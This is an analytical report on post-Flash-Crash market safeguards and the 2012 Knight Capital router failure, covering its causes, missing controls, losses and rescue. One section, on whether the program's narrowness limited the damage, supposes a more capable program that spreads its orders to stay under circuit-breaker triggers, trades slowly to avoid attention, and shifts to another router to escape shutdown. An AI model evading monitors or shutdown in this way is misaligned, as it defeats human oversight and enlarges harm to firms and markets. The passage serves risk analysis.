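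The committee supported the new pauses, cancellation thresholds and quoting rules, but wanted pauses for all except the least traded securities. It also criticized how the pauses worked. They began only after a trade at an extreme price, so mistaken trades had repeatedly halted trading in individual shares, and each halt lasted five minutes even if buyers returned at once. The committee therefore recommended price bands that would block such trades, with a pause only if no willing buyers or sellers appeared within a short time. For the market-wide circuit breakers, it suggested making the first halt as short as ten minutes, allowing halts to be triggered until 3:30 p.m., and measuring declines by the S&P 500 instead of the Dow.

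The committee judged that the five-second pause imposed by Chicago's Stop Logic had worked on 6 May. But it worried that five seconds might not have been enough if real news had caused the fall, and that a series of such pauses would leave time only for programs to respond. It asked the CFTC and the futures exchanges to consider a second, longer pause for cases in which the first failed to attract buyers.

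In two recommendations, the committee urged regulators to test whether brokers' controls under the market access rule worked, and asked the CFTC for strict supervision of firms that send automated orders to futures exchanges. Its members doubted that a large selling program should ever be free to trade far below the market price "without a pause for human review". This was the part of the recommendations most relevant to the order that began at 2:32 p.m.

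Much of the remaining advice was about keeping buyers in the market. Many exchanges pay a small rebate to traders whose waiting orders are filled and charge a fee to those who trade against them. The committee suggested raising both in turbulent periods, as electricity companies charge more at peak hours, so that waiting orders earn more when they are scarcest. It conceded that some traders would withdraw whatever the reward. It also asked the SEC to consider:

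- incentives or rules for high-speed firms that act as market makers to keep quoting near the market price
- a duty on brokers that fill customers' orders in-house to go on filling some of them when prices are volatile
- routing rules that send more orders to the exchanges displaying the best prices
- with the CFTC, a fee on traders who cancel a large share of their orders

The last two recommendations were to publish measures of the imbalance between buying and selling, and to give regulators a single record of all orders and trades. The members doubted that strict duties for market makers would help much, since such duties had done little in past crises, when the risks were too great.

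### What was approved but not yet working

On 31 May 2012, the SEC acted on the committee's two main ideas about halts. It approved limit-up-limit-down, which replaces the single-stock pauses with moving price bands, and it lowered the triggers for the market-wide circuit breakers. *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved* (Nazareth, Citera and colleagues, 2012) gave 4 February 2013 as the planned start of both, but limit-up-limit-down began on 8 April 2013, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*. That was two years after the exchanges proposed it (SEC, 2011), whereas the simpler single-stock pauses were approved five weeks after the crash.

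The new market-wide triggers were falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent in the S&P 500. Either of the first two would halt trading for 15 minutes, and the third would close the market for the day. The SEC calculated that the index had fallen by 7 percent in a day 13 times since 1962, while the old triggers had halted trading on only one day. The Dow fell as much as 9.16 percent on 6 May, so if the S&P 500 fell about as far, the new rule would have stopped all US share trading for 15 minutes near the bottom of the crash.

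After 3:25 p.m., only the 20 percent trigger for a market-wide halt applied. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations* (2012) records that CME Group and two industry associations wanted a 13 percent fall after that time to end trading for the day. The New York exchange company replied that this needed more study, and that a 15-minute halt so late would disrupt the close. The SEC approved the triggers without the proposed change. A fall in the last 25 minutes of trading, the case that most worried Cliff and Northrop, would therefore have triggered no single-stock pause and probably no market-wide halt.

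The single-stock pauses and the cancellation thresholds were themselves still on trial, and both trials were due to end on 31 July 2012, the day before Knight's router failed. FINRA (2012) filed to extend its pause rule to 4 February 2013, and did the same for its cancellation rule in a filing of 23 July that the SEC (2012) published. On the two days, the safeguards for shares therefore stood as follows:

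| Safeguard | Proposed | Approved | In force on 6 May 2010 | In force on 1 August 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide breakers at 10, 20 and 30 percent | — | 1998 | Yes | Yes |
| Cancellation thresholds that officials could widen | — | October 2009 | Yes | Mostly replaced |
| Market access rule | January 2010 | November 2010 | No | Yes |
| Single-stock breakers at 10 percent, larger companies | By June 2010 | June 2010 | No | Yes, 9:45 a.m. to 3:35 p.m. |
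| Fixed cancellation thresholds | June 2010 | September 2010 | No | Yes |
| Ban on stub quotes | September 2010 | November 2010 | No | Yes |
| Single-stock breakers at 30 or 50 percent, other shares | May 2011 | June 2011 | No | Yes |
| Limit-up-limit-down | April 2011 | May 2012 | No | No |
| Market-wide breakers at 7, 13 and 20 percent | September 2011 | May 2012 | No | No |

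## 1 August 2012: the 45 minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange started its Retail Liquidity Program, where trading firms compete to give small investors a better price. The SEC had approved it on 3 July, which left brokers about four weeks to prepare their software. Knight Capital, which did about a tenth of all US share trading, wanted its customers to have access from the first day. At least two competitors chose not to write new software for the launch, according to *Trying to Be Nimble, Knight Capital Stumbles* (2012).

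The fullest account of what followed is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC order that settled the case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings, so they were never tested at trial.

### How an unused function came back into use

Knight put its new code into SMARS, the router that turned parent orders into child orders. SMARS still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and an order with the right setting could still activate it.

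Power Peg originally counted the shares its child orders had bought or sold, and stopped sending orders when the count reached the size of the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's sequence of steps so that it could be used for another application, which left Power Peg without a working count. Knight didn't retest Power Peg afterwards. The fault did no harm for seven years because no order activated Power Peg.

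The new retail code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to each order. "Yes" had once meant "use Power Peg", and now it was supposed to mean "use the retail program". This was safe only if every server had the new code. SMARS ran on eight servers, and Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July. One technician missed the eighth server, where "yes" still meant "use Power Peg". Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to check the work, and nobody checked it.

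A few lines of simplified code show the effect of the missing counter:

```
Power Peg as designed:

    filled = 0
    while filled < size of parent order:
        send a child order
        filled = filled + shares traded

Power Peg on 1 August 2012:

    filled = 0
    while filled < size of parent order:
        send a child order
```

In the second version, nothing updates "filled", so it stays at zero and the loop never ends. Suppose a customer wants to buy 100 shares. The first child order buys all 100. Another part of Knight's system records that the customer's order is complete, but SMARS doesn't receive this information, so it keeps sending orders for more shares.

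Knight could have prevented the failure by deleting Power Peg in 2003, retesting it in 2005 or checking the eighth server in July 2012. Using a new flag would probably have prevented it too, since the old code would not have responded to that flag.

### Four million trades for 212 orders

The market opened at 9:30 a.m. Over the next 45 minutes or so, the loop processed 212 parent orders from small investors, with these results:

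| | Total | Average per parent order |
|---|---|---|
| Trades | over 4 million | about 19,000 |
| Shares traded | over 397 million | about 1.9 million |
| Unwanted positions at the end | $6.65 billion | about $31 million |

Knight made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. They averaged only 100 shares each, so a single trade would have looked ordinary. By the end, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In 74 others, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. The SEC's press release (2013) describes the 4 million as orders, but the settlement order describes them as completed trades and gives the number of child orders only as "millions".

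Nanex, the market data company, noticed that almost all the trades in shares of Exelon, an energy company, alternated between buying at the price sellers were asking and selling at the lower price buyers were offering (quoted in Martens, 2012). Each pair of trades lost about 15 cents a share, and the pattern repeated some 40 times a second. Knight may have had some customers buying Exelon and others selling it, since a loop working on a single customer's order would presumably only buy or only sell. Knight had 212 parent orders in 154 stocks, so some stocks had more than one.

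In 75 of the stocks, Knight did more than 20 percent of the trading and contributed to price moves of more than 5 percent. In 37 of those, the price moved by more than 10 percent and Knight did over half the trading. *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital* (Rexrode, 2012) reported that shares in Wizzard, a small company, rose from $3.50 to over $14. Harley-Davidson fell 12 percent, and the clothing retailer Abercrombie & Fitch rose 9 percent.

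### The warnings and limits inside Knight

The fault first became visible an hour and a half before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., some customers' retail orders for pre-market trading set off automatic e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight's system had sent 97 of these e-mails to a group of employees by the 9:30 open. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages when they arrived. Nobody used them to find the fault after trading began, either.

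The SEC concluded that acting on the e-mails could have prevented the whole event. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) warns against this kind of reasoning. Drawing on the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, it argues that using facts that emerged later to list what people should have done doesn't explain why they acted as they did. The warning is fair for the e-mails. "Power Peg disabled" looks alarming now because we know what Power Peg did. An employee who read it at 8:01 might have been reassured that an obsolete function was switched off.

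The same objection has little force against automatic limits, because they didn't depend on anyone noticing a problem that morning. Knight had one limit of roughly the right kind. When its systems could not match a trade to an unfilled customer order, they put the resulting position in a holding account called the 33 Account. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account's total positions, long and short together. The unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its limit within the first second. Even if the router had started at a tenth of that pace, the account would have passed its limit in about eight seconds.

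But Knight had not connected this limit to anything that could block an order. It relied on staff watching a monitor called PMON, which displayed positions after the trades had happened. PMON gave no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. In heavy trading it also ran late and gave inaccurate figures. Senior staff saw a large position building up in the 33 Account at the open, but because the account held positions from several sources, they could not quickly tell which system was producing this one.

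Knight also had a price cap, which stopped SMARS from sending child orders priced more than 9.5 percent beyond the best price in the market when it received the parent order. If the best offer was $20, for instance, SMARS could not pay more than $21.90. The cap did not cover the 212 parent orders because it excluded orders that Knight received before the open and intended for the opening auction. If it had covered them, it would have blocked child orders only where prices had moved almost 10 percent. That would probably have reduced Knight's trading in the 37 worst-affected stocks and perhaps a few others, but done little in most of the remaining 117.

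Knight had several checks for erroneous orders in the systems that handled orders before they reached SMARS. These checks could not catch the error because the customers' orders were correct and the error arose afterwards. SMARS had no adequate check at its exit, such as comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. Such a check would probably have caught the fault within the first few child orders.

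Knight also had no firm-wide capital limit that could block orders. At its average pace, the router would have reached a $500 million limit in less than three and a half minutes. The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) put the loss at about $10 million a minute. At that rate, Knight would have lost about $35 million before the limit blocked further orders. The loss might have been lower, since prices had not moved far in the first few minutes.

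Controls like these were technically feasible in 2012. Flanagan (2012), in *SEC Addresses Market Technology After Knight Debacle*, reported that the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago had listed measures that could have reduced the loss, including limits on order rates, positions and losses, and a kill switch, which cuts off a firm's trading at once. According to City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake*, the company that later absorbed Knight installed automatic shutdowns at preset thresholds.

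### How Knight came to think it complied with the access rule

Knight's compliance department assessed the firm's controls before the market access rule's first deadline in July 2011. It discussed them with business and technology staff, and together they concluded that Knight complied. The rule was fully in force by August 2012.

Participants in the assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order. Knight's written description of its controls still omitted important systems in early 2012, so later reviewers spent much of their time filling gaps in the document.

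An accident in October 2011 gave Knight a reason to re-examine its controls. After a weekend test, one of its market-making desks kept using test data when trading began on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the desk's system to stop quoting after a trade, restricted it to market hours and added an item to a checklist. These measures made the same accident less likely, but Knight did not check whether some other system could send large numbers of bad orders.

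In March 2012 Thomas Joyce, the chief executive, signed the yearly certificate that the rule requires. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake but still treated it as a breach. It also found that Knight had broken the rule in these ways:

- It had no adequate check on orders as they left SMARS.
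- Its capital limits could not block orders.
- It had too few safeguards for installing new code and for preventing old code from running.
- It had no adequate procedures for staff to follow in an emergency.
- Its reviews and written records were inadequate.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty. A working block on orders leaving the router or on the firm's total positions would probably have ended the event within minutes, even with all the other failings, whereas a correctly worded certificate would not have stopped any orders. The rule was in force but did not contain the damage because Knight had not built the controls the rule required.

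### Why the exchanges' halts did not end it

The single-stock circuit breakers did not apply until 9:45 a.m., so they could not pause trading in any stock during the first third of the event. After that, Knight's buying could have raised a large company's share price by 9 percent every five minutes, just under the trigger, without causing a pause. By 10:15, the price would have risen 68 percent.

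SEC chairman Schapiro said that circuit breakers had halted trading in individual stocks and helped to limit the event's impact, according to a summary by the law firm CMS (2012). The halts may well have prevented more extreme prices in those stocks. They can't have saved Knight much money, because a five-minute pause covers only a ninth of the 45 minutes, and the loop could continue when trading resumed. The SEC found that Knight's trading combined large volume with a price move above 5 percent in 75 of the 154 stocks. The other 79 apparently lacked that combination, and in most of them the price probably did not move enough to trigger a halt.

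The market-wide circuit breakers were even less likely to help. They required a 10 percent fall in the Dow, but Knight was buying some shares and selling others. Its purchases exceeded its sales by only about $350 million, so their effects on the general level of prices largely cancelled out. The lower triggers that regulators had approved in May 2012 would not have helped either.

Trading volume was the obvious warning sign. According to *The Knight Fiasco* (Pisani, 2012), about 300 million shares had traded on the New York Stock Exchange by shortly after 10 a.m., more than twice the normal number. But the exchange had limited authority to act on high volume, because most of its measures against erratic trading responded to price swings.

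In September, Joyce predicted that regulators would introduce circuit breakers based on volume, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches* (2012). At a December hearing, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Computerized Trading Venues* (2013), Senator Mike Crapo described kill switches that would turn off a firm's trading once its volume passed a preset maximum. Crapo said that many firms and exchanges seemed to favour them, but that the industry was still working on how to introduce them.

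A volume limit for each firm would very probably have caught Knight, but it would have been hard to set, since a firm with a tenth of the market trades heavily on any busy day. SMARS sent orders to several trading venues, and each venue could see only its own share of them. A switch at one exchange might have reacted slowly, or might have sent more of the orders elsewhere if the router treated the exchange as unavailable.

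### Who noticed, and who stopped the orders

People noticed the problem almost at once. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and De La Merced (2012), in *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No 'Off' Switch*, compared the New York Stock Exchange's volume in each minute with the average of the previous seven days:

| Time | Volume compared with the average |
|---|---|
| First minute after 9:30 | 12 percent higher |
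| Third minute | 116 percent higher |
| 9:58, the peak | six times greater |
| 10:15 | near the average |

Exchange officials saw volume jump shortly after the opening bell and contacted the SEC, which was also watching. Within minutes they traced the orders to Knight. Duncan Niederauer, the exchange's chief executive, said the exchange contacted Knight "within minutes" of the open. INSEAD Knowledge reports that officials on the trading floor told Knight it was the source of the unusual trading. Some of Knight's own employees also sent alarmed messages to managers.

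Knight had been warned from outside, and its own staff could see that something was wrong, yet the orders continued for more than half an hour. David Lauer, who had recently worked as a trader at a high-speed firm, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that it would have been surprising for them to continue for even a minute or two.

Knight's role as a market maker may be one reason for the delay. Fortune's *Why Knight won't be the only one* (2012) points out that a high-frequency trader can stop trading at the first sign of trouble, whereas a market maker must stay open unless there is a major error. This might explain some reluctance to stop all of Knight's trading, but it is a weaker reason for leaving SMARS running, because the router normally accounted for only about 1 percent of US share trading, compared with about 10 percent for the whole firm.

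The SEC's explanation is more convincing. Knight had no procedure that told technology staff when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. They also had trouble finding the source of the problem. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, a retelling that draws partly on former insiders, describes employees scrambling to work out what had happened as the positions grew.

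Staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new retail code from the seven servers that had received it, a natural response to a problem on the first day of new software. The new code had kept those servers from running Power Peg. Incoming orders still had their flags set to "yes", so restoring the old version activated Power Peg on those seven servers too. If the eight servers shared the retail orders equally, the share of incoming orders reaching the faulty function rose from about an eighth to all of them.

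The SEC's order doesn't give the time of this change or the number of trades it caused. Exchange volume rose until 9:58, which would fit a change made somewhere in the first half hour, but other traders trying to profit from the pattern may also have added to the volume. The SEC's order is also unclear about how many customer orders were involved. It says the 212 parent orders arrived before the open, then mentions "additional incoming parent orders" after the change, without explaining whether the 212 include them.

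Sources disagree about who stopped the trading. *Trying to Be Nimble, Knight Capital Stumbles*, an early newspaper account, credits the exchange with shutting Knight down after about 45 minutes. The SEC's later order refers to the time when "Knight stopped sending the orders". Knight Capital Group (2012) said on 2 August that the software was no longer on its systems. The order is the stronger source because it followed an investigation, and the New York exchange could have refused only the orders sent to its own markets. Knight therefore probably disconnected or disabled the router itself, though the exchange may have cut off Knight's access at about the same time. None of these accounts identifies the person who stopped the trading or describes the final step.

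Human intervention ended the event, but it was slow, and the attempted repair had already added to the damage. Judging by the volume figures, the flow of orders may have weakened well before 10:15. Staff may have shut down parts of the system one after another, or other traders may have left as the chance of easy profits faded.

### Whether narrowness limited the damage

Power Peg could trade only the stocks named in the parent orders it received, which confined the damage to 154 of several thousand stocks. When an exchange paused trading in one of them, Power Peg could not move the money into another stock. It also had no way to open a second connection to the market when Knight cut off the first, or to hide its trades from the people looking for them.

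The last of these restrictions mattered most. The program did nothing to prevent anyone from stopping it, but stopping it still took 45 minutes because Knight's staff had not identified the source and had no instructions to disconnect first and investigate later. Once they found the right system, switching it off was enough. If the program had been able to move its orders to another of Knight's routers, the staff would have had to find and disconnect that one too while the loss kept growing.

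Narrowness did not limit the quantity traded, however. The sell program of May 2010 would have stopped after 75,000 contracts without intervention. Power Peg once had a similar limit, the size of the customer's order, but Knight accidentally disabled it in 2005. On 1 August the quantity depended on the number of flagged orders, the speed of the servers, other traders' willingness to buy and sell, and how long Knight took to end the loop.

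Power Peg's narrowness also helped cause the loss. It was meant to fill a customer's order. A more capable program for the same purpose would have checked whether the order was already complete, using information available elsewhere in Knight's system, and would have stopped after buying the 100 shares. Even a slightly broader program that checked only the 33 Account or its own trade log might have detected that it had filled the same customer's order thousands of times.

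A more capable program would have been worse only if the fault had been in its goal. If Knight had mistakenly instructed such a program to buy as many shares as possible, the program could have spread its orders over more stocks to avoid moving any price 10 percent in five minutes, which would have triggered a circuit breaker. It could also have traded more slowly at each exchange to avoid attention. It might have paid less for each share than Power Peg did, but it could have built a much larger position before anyone intervened.

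### What another 45 minutes might have added

If the average pace had continued for another 45 minutes, Knight would have traded about 800 million shares in total and held about $13.3 billion of unwanted positions. The simplest estimate of the loss would also have doubled, from $460 million to $920 million. That is probably too low, because large purchases push prices up and large sales push them down, so each additional share costs more to acquire and to get rid of.

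In Exelon, a pair of trades lost about 15 cents a share, or 7.5 cents for each share traded. If Knight had lost that much on all 397 million shares, the total would have been about $30 million. The rest of the loss, more than $400 million, must have come mainly from prices moving against Knight's positions, both while it was building them and when it got rid of them.

A simple formula for the loss is:

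L = c × Q^(1 + b)

Here Q is the value of the unwanted positions, c is a constant chosen so that positions of $6.65 billion give a loss of $460 million, and b measures how fast the loss per dollar grows with the size of the positions. If b is 0, the loss is about 7 cents per dollar at any size. If b is 1, the loss per dollar doubles when the positions double. The table shows the additional loss for three values of b. Its last column assumes that the router traded at twice its average pace in the extra 45 minutes, to allow for the possibility that all eight servers were running Power Peg by then.

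| Loss per dollar of unwanted shares | Added loss at the average pace | Added loss at twice that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (b = 0) | $460 million | $920 million |
| Grows with the square root of the positions (b = 0.5) | about $840 million | about $1.9 billion |
| Grows in proportion to the positions (b = 1) | about $1.4 billion | about $3.7 billion |

These figures assume that the loop kept running in the same stocks, that flagged orders remained available to it, and that no exchange or clearing firm cut Knight off. The doubled pace is a guess. The highest figures are unlikely, because larger price moves would have triggered more single-stock pauses after 9:45. More traders would also have noticed and offered to take the other side of Knight's trades, which would have slowed the price moves. At the average pace and with no intervention, an added loss of $500 million to $1.4 billion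 seems reasonable.

If the orders were already dwindling, the added loss would have been much smaller. Exchange volume was close to normal by 10:15, which suggests that the router was then trading far below its average pace. The pace may have dropped because staff had begun to shut the system down, but checking this would require a minute-by-minute record of Knight's own trades.

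## Who absorbed Knight's loss, and how near it came to spreading

When the router stopped on the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It could hope the exchanges would cancel the trades, or find someone to take over the positions before prices moved further.

### Why most of the trades stood

The New York Stock Exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks, while the SEC later counted 154. That afternoon the exchange cancelled trades in only six of the stocks it reviewed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms' shares* (2012). NPR listed the six as Wizzard Software, China Cord Blood, Reaves Utility Income Fund, E-House, American Reprographics and Quicksilver Resources. The exchange cancelled every trade in these stocks made between 9:30 and 10:15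 at least 30 percent above or below the day's opening price.

Under the 2010 rules, the threshold widened with the number of stocks affected, so the breadth of Knight's error worked against it. Suppose Knight's buying drove up a share that had stood at $40:

| Number of stocks affected | Threshold | Purchases the exchanges would cancel |
|---|---|---|
| One to four | 5 percent | At $42 or more |
| Five to 19 | 10 percent | At $44 or more |
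| 20 or more | 30 percent | At $52 or more |

A purchase at $46 would have stood on 1 August, but the exchanges would have cancelled it if the same fault had affected only 15 stocks.

Even under the 10 percent threshold, Knight would have been left with most of its trades, because officials judged errors by price and Knight's error in most stocks was in the quantity. The exchanges might have cancelled some trades in the 37 worst-affected stocks and perhaps a few more, but probably none in most of the other 117.

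The SEC refused Knight's request for an exemption. Thomas Joyce, the chief executive, said on CNBC that Knight "would have liked to see more flexibility" because this was an error by any definition, the Lincoln Daily News (2012) reported. The Lincoln Daily News dated the request to the weekend of 4 and 5 August. That is odd, because Knight had sold the unwanted positions by then. If the exchanges had cancelled a purchase after Knight resold the shares, Knight would have needed to buy shares again to deliver them. A request on Wednesday 1 August would make more sense, unless Knight wanted some kind of cash adjustment.

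SEC chairman Schapiro defended the rules, saying they gave the market certainty about which trades the exchanges could break, according to CMS's summary. In an October speech (SEC, 2012), she listed them among the reforms that help prevent disorderly trading. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reports that she also said the agency had no concrete plan to change them in response to Knight.

This argument has some force. The traders who sold to Knight while it was driving prices up kept those prices from rising further. If they had expected the SEC to undo their trades as a favour to a large broker, they might have held back, as some firms did in May 2010. Knight had an interest in clear rules too. In describing the confusion over cancelled trades in 2010, the SEC cited a written statement by Knight's general counsel, apparently as an example of the complaints.

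The scale was another obstacle to cancelling the trades, because Knight had traded 397 million shares, about 72 times as many as the exchanges cancelled after the Flash Crash. Many of the firms that traded with Knight had presumably hedged or resold, so cancelling their trades would have left them with positions they hadn't chosen.

Canceling the trades, however, would have spread the loss over many traders, few of whom would have been in danger. Refusing to cancel them left nearly all of the loss with Knight, which made Knight more likely to fail. Whether refusing was also safer for the financial system depended on Knight's ability to bear the loss.

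### The sale of the positions

Knight was reluctant to sell the shares on the open market. The blog post *All Eyes on Knight Capital Group Inc (NYSE:KCG) Now After Recent Turmoil* (2012) cites a CNBC report, based on unnamed sources, that Goldman Sachs took over the positions the same day and charged Knight $440 million. By that weekend, Goldman was also advising Knight in its search for a rescuer, according to Bloomberg's *On the ropes, Knight Capital seeks buyers* (2012).

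The word "charged" could wrongly suggest a fee on top of the trading loss. Knight put its whole loss from selling the shares at $440 million, as Popper (2012) reported in The New York Times. That figure must include any loss from prices moving against Knight before the sale. Since $440 million is 6.6 percent of the $6.65 billion of positions, Goldman's discount was probably well below 6.6 percent. If Knight had already lost 4 percent from price moves, for instance, the discount would have been 2.6 percent.

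Knight was paying to end its exposure. Once other traders knew that it had to sell 80 stocks and buy back 74, they could trade ahead of it and make each trade more expensive. The sale turned an uncertain loss into a nearly fixed one within a day. The final trading loss was $457.6 million, and related costs brought the total to $461.1 million, according to WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results*.

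The sale to Goldman also dealt with a delivery problem. The SEC found that Knight had sold shares short without first borrowing them or making sure that it could. Knight had to deliver those shares by settlement on Monday 6 August. If the sale went through the same clearing house and settled on the same date as the original trades, the shares Knight owed and the shares it was due to receive would have cancelled out, leaving only a cash debt roughly equal to the trading loss.

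### The run on Knight and the rescue

Knight's accounts for 30 June, a month before the failure, show why this debt was dangerous. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-Q* (2012), its quarterly report to the SEC, lists $364.8 million in cash, nearly $93 million less than the eventual trading loss. The firm also had an unused $200 million credit line and over a billion dollars of shares, but it had already pledged many of the shares to lenders.

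Knight regularly tested whether it could survive two weeks of financial stress, including "operational events", and reported that throughout the second quarter it had enough liquid assets to pass. It considered the first one to three days the most critical. The test evidently didn't include a loss this large, or didn't allow for how customers and lenders would react to one.

On the Wednesday, Knight suggested that its market-making customers send their orders elsewhere, and some of its trading partners then stopped using it. In a notice about the rescue, Knight Capital Group (2012) described a loss of confidence and a "liquidity crisis" that would have threatened its ability to operate without immediate action. This resembled a bank run, because a broker relies on customers' orders for income and on loans to finance the shares it holds, and it can lose both while it still owns more than it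 owes.

On Monday 6 August, the day the faulty trades were due to settle, Jefferies, Blackstone, Getco, Stephens, Stifel Nicolaus and TD Ameritrade invested $400 million in Knight. In return they received preferred stock that they could convert into about 267 million ordinary shares, or 73 percent of the company, at $1.50 a share. The New York Stock Exchange let Knight skip the usual shareholder vote because the company's survival was at stake.

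In the announcement by Knight Capital Group (2012), Joyce said the money had restored Knight's capital to a level that "more than offsets the loss". The $400 million in rescue money was less than the $440 million loss, so this can be true only after tax. In its third-quarter results, Knight Capital Group (2012) reported a loss of $602.9 million before tax benefits and $389.9 million after them, a reduction of about 35 percent. At that rate, tax relief would have covered about $160 million of the trading loss, though its value depended on Knight having taxable profits to set the loss against. Taxpayers therefore probably bore part of the loss, even though the rescue money was private.

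The existing shareholders bore most of the rest. Investors outside the company held shares worth $838.8 million at the end of June, according to Knight Capital Group's annual report, *Form 10-K*. By October the share price was $2.64, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012). At that price, all 97.8 million old shares, including those held by insiders, were worth about $258 million.

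The shareholders' losses exceeded the trading loss partly because the rescuers got their shares cheaply. Knight valued this discount at $373.4 million in its accounts, so the rescuers received shares worth roughly $770 million for their $400 million. They supplied cash when Knight needed it and took a real risk that it would fail anyway, but they were well paid for that risk and, on these figures, absorbed none of the August loss.

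Some customers returned quickly. The online broker E-Trade resumed sending orders on the Monday, and *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue* (Arab News, 2012) reported that two large brokerages had done so. Others took longer. *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (Gandel, 2012) cited an estimate from the research firm Tabb Group that volume on Knight Match, a trading system popular with high-frequency traders, fell 44 percent in August.

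Knight survived the immediate crisis but lost its independence within a year. It agreed in December 2012 to merge with Getco, one of its rescuers, and they completed the merger on 1 July 2013, according to KCG, the company they formed.

### Capital as a brake and as a cushion

A firm's limited capital could contain a trading failure in two ways. The firm could run out of buying power before its positions grow too large, or its capital could absorb the loss, so that its owners bear it and its creditors don't.

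Knight's capital did not limit its positions at all. They reached about 18 times its cash and more than four times its equity (assets minus debts). Knight could trade on this scale because buyers had three business days to pay for shares, and the exchanges accepted its orders without checking its bank balance. Capital can stop orders only if someone sets a limit based on it and a computer checks each order against that limit before sending it. The market access rule required Knight to have such a limit, but Knight had none for the firm as a whole.

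The cushion held. Knight's equity was $1,497 million on 30 June. About $433 million of this was goodwill and other intangible assets, such as customer relationships, which a failing firm can rarely sell for their value in the accounts. The rest, $1,064 million, is a better guide to how much it could lose. The table compares Knight's resources with the gross position of $6.65 billion:

| Resource on 30 June 2012 | Amount | Loss on the position that would equal it |
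|---|---|---|
| Net capital of Knight's two main US brokers | $292 million | 4.4 percent |
| Cash of the whole group | $365 million | 5.5 percent |
| Equity without intangible assets | $1,064 million | 16.0 percent |
| All equity | $1,497 million | 22.5 percent |

These amounts overlap, so they can't be added together. The actual loss, 6.9 percent of the position, exceeded Knight's cash and its brokers' net capital, but more than half of Knight's equity remained, even excluding intangible assets. This fits the account that Knight was solvent on paper but close to failing because it might not be able to pay on time.

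Knight reported that its brokers had complied with the net capital rule "at all times", but the SEC found "significant net capital problems". The two brokers in the table merged at the end of June, and their combined net capital was smaller than the August loss. The parent company had another $294 million in cash and liquid investments. If it had immediately passed about two thirds of that to the merged broker, the broker could have absorbed the loss and still met its net capital requirement, which had been about $22 million for the two brokers combined.

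Knight's claim is harder to believe for the hours before the sale. Even a 10 percent deduction from the value of a broker's shares under the rule would have come to $350 million on the unwanted purchases alone. Both descriptions could be accurate if Knight meant its position at the end of each day, but "at all times" suggests that it meant during the day as well.

Knight's $1,064 million capital cushion would not have lasted much longer if the router had kept running. On the assumptions used earlier to estimate the cost of another 45 minutes, it would have run out after a further 59 minutes if the loss per dollar of shares had stayed constant, 34 minutes if that loss had grown with the square root of the positions, and 23 minutes if it had grown in proportion to them. These estimates assume the router's average pace, and it may have been trading more slowly by 10:15. Still, they suggest that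 Knight's capital was sufficient only because people stopped the orders when they did.

### How far the balance of the positions helped

Knight's purchases and short sales nearly offset each other. If all share prices had fallen 5 percent before the sale, Knight would have lost $175 million on the shares it owned and gained about $158 million on those it had sold short, a net loss of about $18 million. If it had owned all $6.65 billion of the shares, the same fall would have cost it about $330 million.

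Knight estimated that a 10 percent fall in prices would have cost it $41.9 million on the shares and other securities it held on 30 June. The same fall would have cost about $35 million on the positions it held on 1 August, so by this measure they were safer than its ordinary holdings. Yet they lost over $450 million on a day when, according to the Daily Maverick, the S&P 500 fell only 0.3 percent.

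The balance between Knight's long and short positions couldn't protect it from the effects of its own trading. Its buying had pushed some share prices up and its selling had pushed others down. When it stopped, those prices tended to reverse, so it lost on both its long and short positions. A risk measure that subtracts short positions from long ones leaves out this danger.

Nobody at Knight had arranged the balance between purchases and sales. The direction of each position presumably depended on whether small investors were buying or selling that stock. If a coin toss had decided each of the 154 directions, about 77 would have been purchases, give or take six, and the actual number was 80. With equal positions of $43 million each, the typical difference between the two sides would have been about $540 million, and Knight's was $350 million. A rough balance was therefore likely as long as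 the customers' orders were independent of one another.

They might not have been independent on a more frightening day, when many small investors sell at once. In the extreme case, if every position had been on the same side, a market move of about 9 percent against Knight would have cost it roughly $600 million. Together with the actual loss, that would have used up all its equity apart from intangible assets. The Dow was down slightly more than 9 percent at its low on 6 May 2010. Knight was lucky that its router failed on a calm day, which probably also made it easier to find a buyer for the positions.

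### The clearing house and Knight's creditors

Knight's US broker was a member of the National Securities Clearing Corporation, the clearing house for shares, according to Knight Capital Americas' *Statement of Financial Condition*. The broker cleared almost all of its own US share trades, so there was usually no larger bank between it and the clearing house to absorb a missed payment.

If Knight had failed on the Wednesday, before selling the positions, the clearing house might have had to sell $3.5 billion of shares and buy $3.15 billion. If it had lost 6.9 percent, as Knight did, its loss would have been about $460 million. It would first have used the collateral Knight had deposited. If that had been, say, $200 million, the remaining $260 million would have come from the clearing house's other resources, possibly including other members' money. A forced sale by a clearing house might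 also have fetched worse prices than a private deal with Goldman.

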